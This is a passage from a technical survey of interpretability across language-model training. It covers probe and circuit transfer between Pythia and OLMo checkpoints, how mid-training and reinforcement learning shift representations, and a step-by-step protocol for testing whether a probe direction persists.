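Early in training, the fastest run's loss was 2.08 nats lower than the slowest run's, but by the end all the losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. A comparison of training methods at an early checkpoint could therefore favour whichever method trains the readout faster, even if it has no lasting advantage. Each condition had only one run. The effect may also be smaller in larger models, where the readout holds a smaller share of the parameters (about 10% in Pythia-1B, compared with about 42% in these models).

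A wrong answer from a very early checkpoint is weak evidence that the information is missing. The problem is smaller after the reorganization, because each hidden state then works best with the readout from its own checkpoint or a neighbouring one.

### Does an old probe work on a newer checkpoint?

The direction that encodes a piece of information can change during training even if the information persists. A probe trained on an early checkpoint would then fail on later ones. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, tested directly whether probes can be reused on later checkpoints. Their probes use a model's internal activations for a question to predict whether the model will answer correctly. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and programming.

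The table shows the AUC of probes trained on OLMo 3 7B at step 200,000 of more than 1.4 million. It compares a small transformer that reads the hidden states of every layer with a LoRA probe, which adds small trained corrections to the model's own weights.

| Probe | At step 200,000 | At the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| LoRA | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The LoRA probe probably deteriorates because its corrections were fitted to weights that have since changed. A linear probe had an AUC of only 0.58 even at the checkpoint it was trained on, so it had little predictive ability to carry over to other checkpoints. In Apertus-8B, a small-transformer probe trained at step 400,000 scored 0.74 on the final checkpoint, compared with 0.79 for one trained on that checkpoint.

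Liu and colleagues conclude that the relation between hidden states and correct answers hardly changes during training. But a probe could also do well by recognizing hard questions, since the same questions tend to stay hard. Their test with damaged models fits this explanation. When they added noise to the weights of one checkpoint, its score fell from 50% to 29%, but the probe predicted 46%. The probe's AUC stayed above 0.75, so an old probe can still rank questions well while misjudging how many the model will answer correctly.

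Steering directions are vectors that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. No published study seems to have taken one from an early pretraining checkpoint and tried it on a later one, but the nearest evidence is discouraging. When Stecher and colleagues put the step-1,000 directions of long-lived features into the final SAEs, the loss rose at least as much as when they removed the features. An early steering direction could similarly fail on a later checkpoint, even if the feature behind it still responds to the same tokens.

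### Features present and features missing

Finding a feature at an early checkpoint is stronger evidence about the final model than failing to find one. Most of the features that formed during Pythia's training lasted, but many of the more complex ones appeared only after step 10,000. Firing patterns at step 1,000 also give some indication of which features will persist, though most candidates identified this way do not persist.

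A dictionary fitted at one checkpoint can describe another poorly. He et al. fitted one to the final readout of Pythia-160M and found that it failed to reconstruct the readouts of early checkpoints. This makes sense, since the word categories in the dictionary had barely formed by then. If someone used such a dictionary to estimate when features form, a low score early in training could mean either that the features were missing or that reconstructing the early readout required different directions.

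Fitting a separate SAE to each checkpoint avoids this problem, but those SAEs used 11% to 14% of their features for each row, compared with 2% to 3.5% for a dictionary of the same size fitted to all the checkpoints together. The shared dictionary reconstructed eight checkpoints it was not fitted to nearly as well as the ones it was fitted to, though the earliest of the eight was step 10,000.

Even with a shared dictionary, the results depend on the earliest checkpoint included. In Pythia-1B, 24% of the dictionary's features peaked early and then decayed, but only 0.02% did when the researchers left out everything before step 256. Researchers who report how many features a network discards should therefore state which checkpoints they used.

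### The same answers from a different circuit

A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to perform a task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits through the pretraining of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

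Tigges et al. found that the attention heads needed for a task, such as those that copy the right name, emerged after models of different sizes had trained on similar amounts of text. Individual heads later lost their role or were replaced by others, but the overall method stayed the same. They concluded that a circuit found at one checkpoint can still be informative after more training. He et al. point out that head scores computed through the model's readout are affected by changes in both the head and the readout, so some of the early dates for when heads emerged may reflect both.

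Later work at the level of neurons supports the general conclusion but shows how much can change underneath. Yao and colleagues measured a circuit's effect by how strongly the model prefers the correct verb, *G*, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the correct and incorrect forms. If *G* is positive for one sentence, it should be negative when the subject's number changes but the verbs stay in the same order. They then ran the first sentence with the circuit's activations taken from the second:

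$$\text{sufficiency}=\frac{G_{\text{first}}-G_{\text{swapped}}}{G_{\text{first}}-G_{\text{second}}}$$

In the finished Pythia-1B, the two sentences gave preferences of 3.48 and −3.48. Swapping the circuit's 18 neurons and one attention head lowered the first value to −2.29. The circuit's sufficiency was therefore 83%, the drop of 5.77 divided by the 6.96 gap between the sentences. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages instead lowered the first value from 3.48 to 0.76, so the circuit also accounted for 78% of the original preference.

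The model relied on other heads earlier in training. At step 2,000, when its accuracy was already 99%, two heads in the last layer carried nearly all of the information about whether the subject was singular or plural to the verb's position. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important, and it remained so until the end of training. The set of three leading heads also changed between step 2,000 and the end in all ten Pythia-410M runs.

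The neurons lasted better. Of the 21 neurons in Pythia-1B's circuit at step 18,000, 18 were still in the final circuit, although many now worked through the new head. Circuits in most runs shrank early in training and then levelled off. In two of the Pythia-410M runs, the circuits suddenly grew to include more neurons after spikes in the training loss, around steps 83,000 and 123,000.

Part of the apparent turnover in circuits comes from the cutoffs used to define them. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) searched ten Pythia-160M runs for the smallest set of heads that could carry an answer on a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%. The size of this set changed between 106 of the 161 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints whose accuracy differed by less than two percentage points. With a 90% cutoff, a head that goes from 89% to 91% hardly changes, but it can change the result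 from "no single head is enough" to "one head is enough". The differences between seeds were often too large for cutoffs to explain. The best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run and 23.6% in another.

A low overlap between early and final circuits can have different causes, as in the induction heads that Xu tracked. In OLMo, the early and final groups of heads differed because new heads had joined and none had left. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads had lost almost all of their selectivity by the end of training.

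One can fairly expect from an intermediate checkpoint that some late head will carry the subject's number to the verb, but it is much harder to predict which head.

### The inputs that drive a layer

A list of dominant inputs is the least safe finding to carry over from a partly trained network to the finished one. In ResNet-164, an image that was dominant at the end of training had lost its large activations at epoch 240 of 300, so even a late checkpoint could have given the wrong list. Language models are more predictable in one respect, because massive activations usually stay at the first token once they have formed. But knowing their position in the text is little help in identifying which kinds of text matter to a layer.

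### The end of pretraining is another checkpoint

Most public checkpoints come from pretraining, but developers usually keep training the model before they release it. Mid-training uses a smaller, more selective collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that meet some standard, such as solving a mathematics problem correctly.

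Abilities can change a great deal in the first of these stages. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B through about 4 trillion tokens and then through two short runs on selected data with a falling learning rate. During the short runs, accuracy rose from 38% to 98% on a multiple-choice task about colours and from 2% to 37% on addition. Removing the 30% of components ranked most important for the colour task cut accuracy to about 29%, while removing random components of the same total capacity cut it to between 38% and 63%. When only 10% was removed, random components mattered as much as the top-ranked ones, so an ablation without this control would have been misleading.

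Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) measured how later training stages change a model's geometry in *PRISM*. They mid-trained several models on about 27 billion tokens of mathematics, code, science and general text, then applied reinforcement learning. For three models with about 8 billion parameters, they computed linear CKA between the stages at each layer, using 200 texts and averaging the activations over each text's tokens.

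Mid-training changed the geometry more on some kinds of text than on others. In the last layer of Granite-3.3, the CKA between the base and mid-trained models was about 0.89 on Wikipedia articles, a fairly modest change, but 0.63 on mathematics problems. Nemotron-H's score fell to 0.41 on mathematics problems in one of its later layers. LLaMA-3.1 changed most on web text, with a score of 0.71 in one layer, compared with 0.78 on mathematics.

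Reinforcement learning hardly affected the scores. Between the mid-trained and final models, CKA was above 0.998 in every layer, for every model and kind of text. But two of the models became much better at held-out mathematics problems:

| Model | Solved after mid-training | Solved after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 43.1% | 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H | 61.6% | 83.0% |

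The high scores need caution because Runwal and colleagues used the plain CKA formula. With 200 texts and 4,096 activations per text, as in LLaMA-3.1, even random numbers would score about 0.95. The team's weight measurements still make a small change in the representations plausible. In Granite-3.3, mid-training changed the weights by 17.5% of their length, and reinforcement learning changed them by 0.03%.

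Averaging over tokens could also hide a change at a single position. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions separately at different positions, using German texts that the models had to attribute to a human or an AI. In OLMo 2, Apertus and OLMo 3, CKA was between 0.97 and 0.999 at the tokens of the text, but the median over layers was only 0.65 to 0.85 at the position where the answer forms. These scores are biased upwards too, but the bias doesn't explain the difference. Most of this post-training included supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't contradict the finding about reinforcement learning, but it does show that an average over a text can miss the place where a model changes most.

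Laubrock also moved linear probes between the base and post-trained versions of six models, and measured the loss of sensitivity in *d*′, where 0 is chance and 1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76. The average loss was at most 0.15 at any depth at the tokens of the text, but 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network at the answer position. Many of the text probes were already at the maximum, which makes small losses hard to see, but the results were much the same for short chat messages, where the probes were below the maximum.

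At this stage, too, a model can contain information that its answers don't reflect. Probes could separate human from AI texts in every model, but post-training made the models' answers less accurate on average. For true and false statements containing a negation, the probes were nearly perfect before and after post-training, while several base models answered poorly and improved with post-training.

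Examining a base model at the end of pretraining can't fully show what the finished model will be like, because that depends partly on how developers choose to train it next. Runwal and colleagues mid-trained Granite-3.3 with and without science data. Both versions moved almost the same distance from the base model, but in quite different directions (cosine similarity 0.52). After the same reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, the version mid-trained with science data scored 53% on a set of difficult science questions, and the other scored 36%.

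### Checking one claim

Suppose a researcher finds that, at step 2,000 of one Pythia-410M run, a direction in the final hidden state encodes whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The researcher wants to know whether the same direction will still encode this at step 143,000. All the checkpoints are public, so testing this takes little compute.

1. **Fix the standard first.** One option is to require that the old probe keep at least 80% of a new probe's advantage over chance, (old − 0.5)/(new − 0.5). With accuracies of 0.95 and 0.98, it keeps 94%.
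2. **Find out what the probe would score without training.** This means fitting it to the same prompts in the untrained network, to the words alone, and to shuffled labels. In Laubrock's study, classifiers that only counted words did as well as the probes or better.
3. **Measure the noise.** Two probes fitted at step 2,000 on different prompts show how much the direction varies when the network does not change.
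4. **Apply the old probe to later checkpoints.** Steps 4,000, 8,000, 18,000, 50,000 and 143,000 would cover the run. At each, one also fits a new probe and records the model's own answers. It is worth including a neighbour of every important checkpoint, because a single one can be odd. The readout of Pythia-1B has an unexplained irregularity near step 116,000.
5. **Allow for rotation.** If the old probe fails, one can rotate the later hidden states to match the earlier ones as closely as possible, using unrelated text, and try it again.
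6. **Change the inputs.** A probe trained on "The keys to the cabinet" should also work on "The author that admires the senators" and on natural sentences, with nouns it has not seen. Laubrock's probe for AI-written news sorted chat messages the wrong way round in several models. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) guards against this by fitting a probe for truth to several kinds of statements at once, including translations and facts about cities, before applying it to fine-tuned models.
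7. **Repeat everything in the other nine runs.** The directions cannot be compared between seeds, because the neurons do not line up, so each run needs its own probe. What one compares is how often the claim holds.

The table gives invented accuracies at the last checkpoint and how to read them.

| New probe | Old probe | Old probe after rotation | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 | The direction has carried over |
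| 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.94 | The information is still there, and its direction turned along with the rest of the layer |
| 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.62 | The information is still there, but the layer encodes it differently |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | A linear probe can no longer find most of the information |

None of these results shows that the model uses the direction. To test that, one could swap the activations along it between singular and plural sentences, as Yao and colleagues did with neurons, and check that this changes the model's output while swaps along random directions do not.

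Ten seeds also leave a good deal of uncertainty. A claim that holds in only 74% of training runs would still hold in all ten about one time in twenty.
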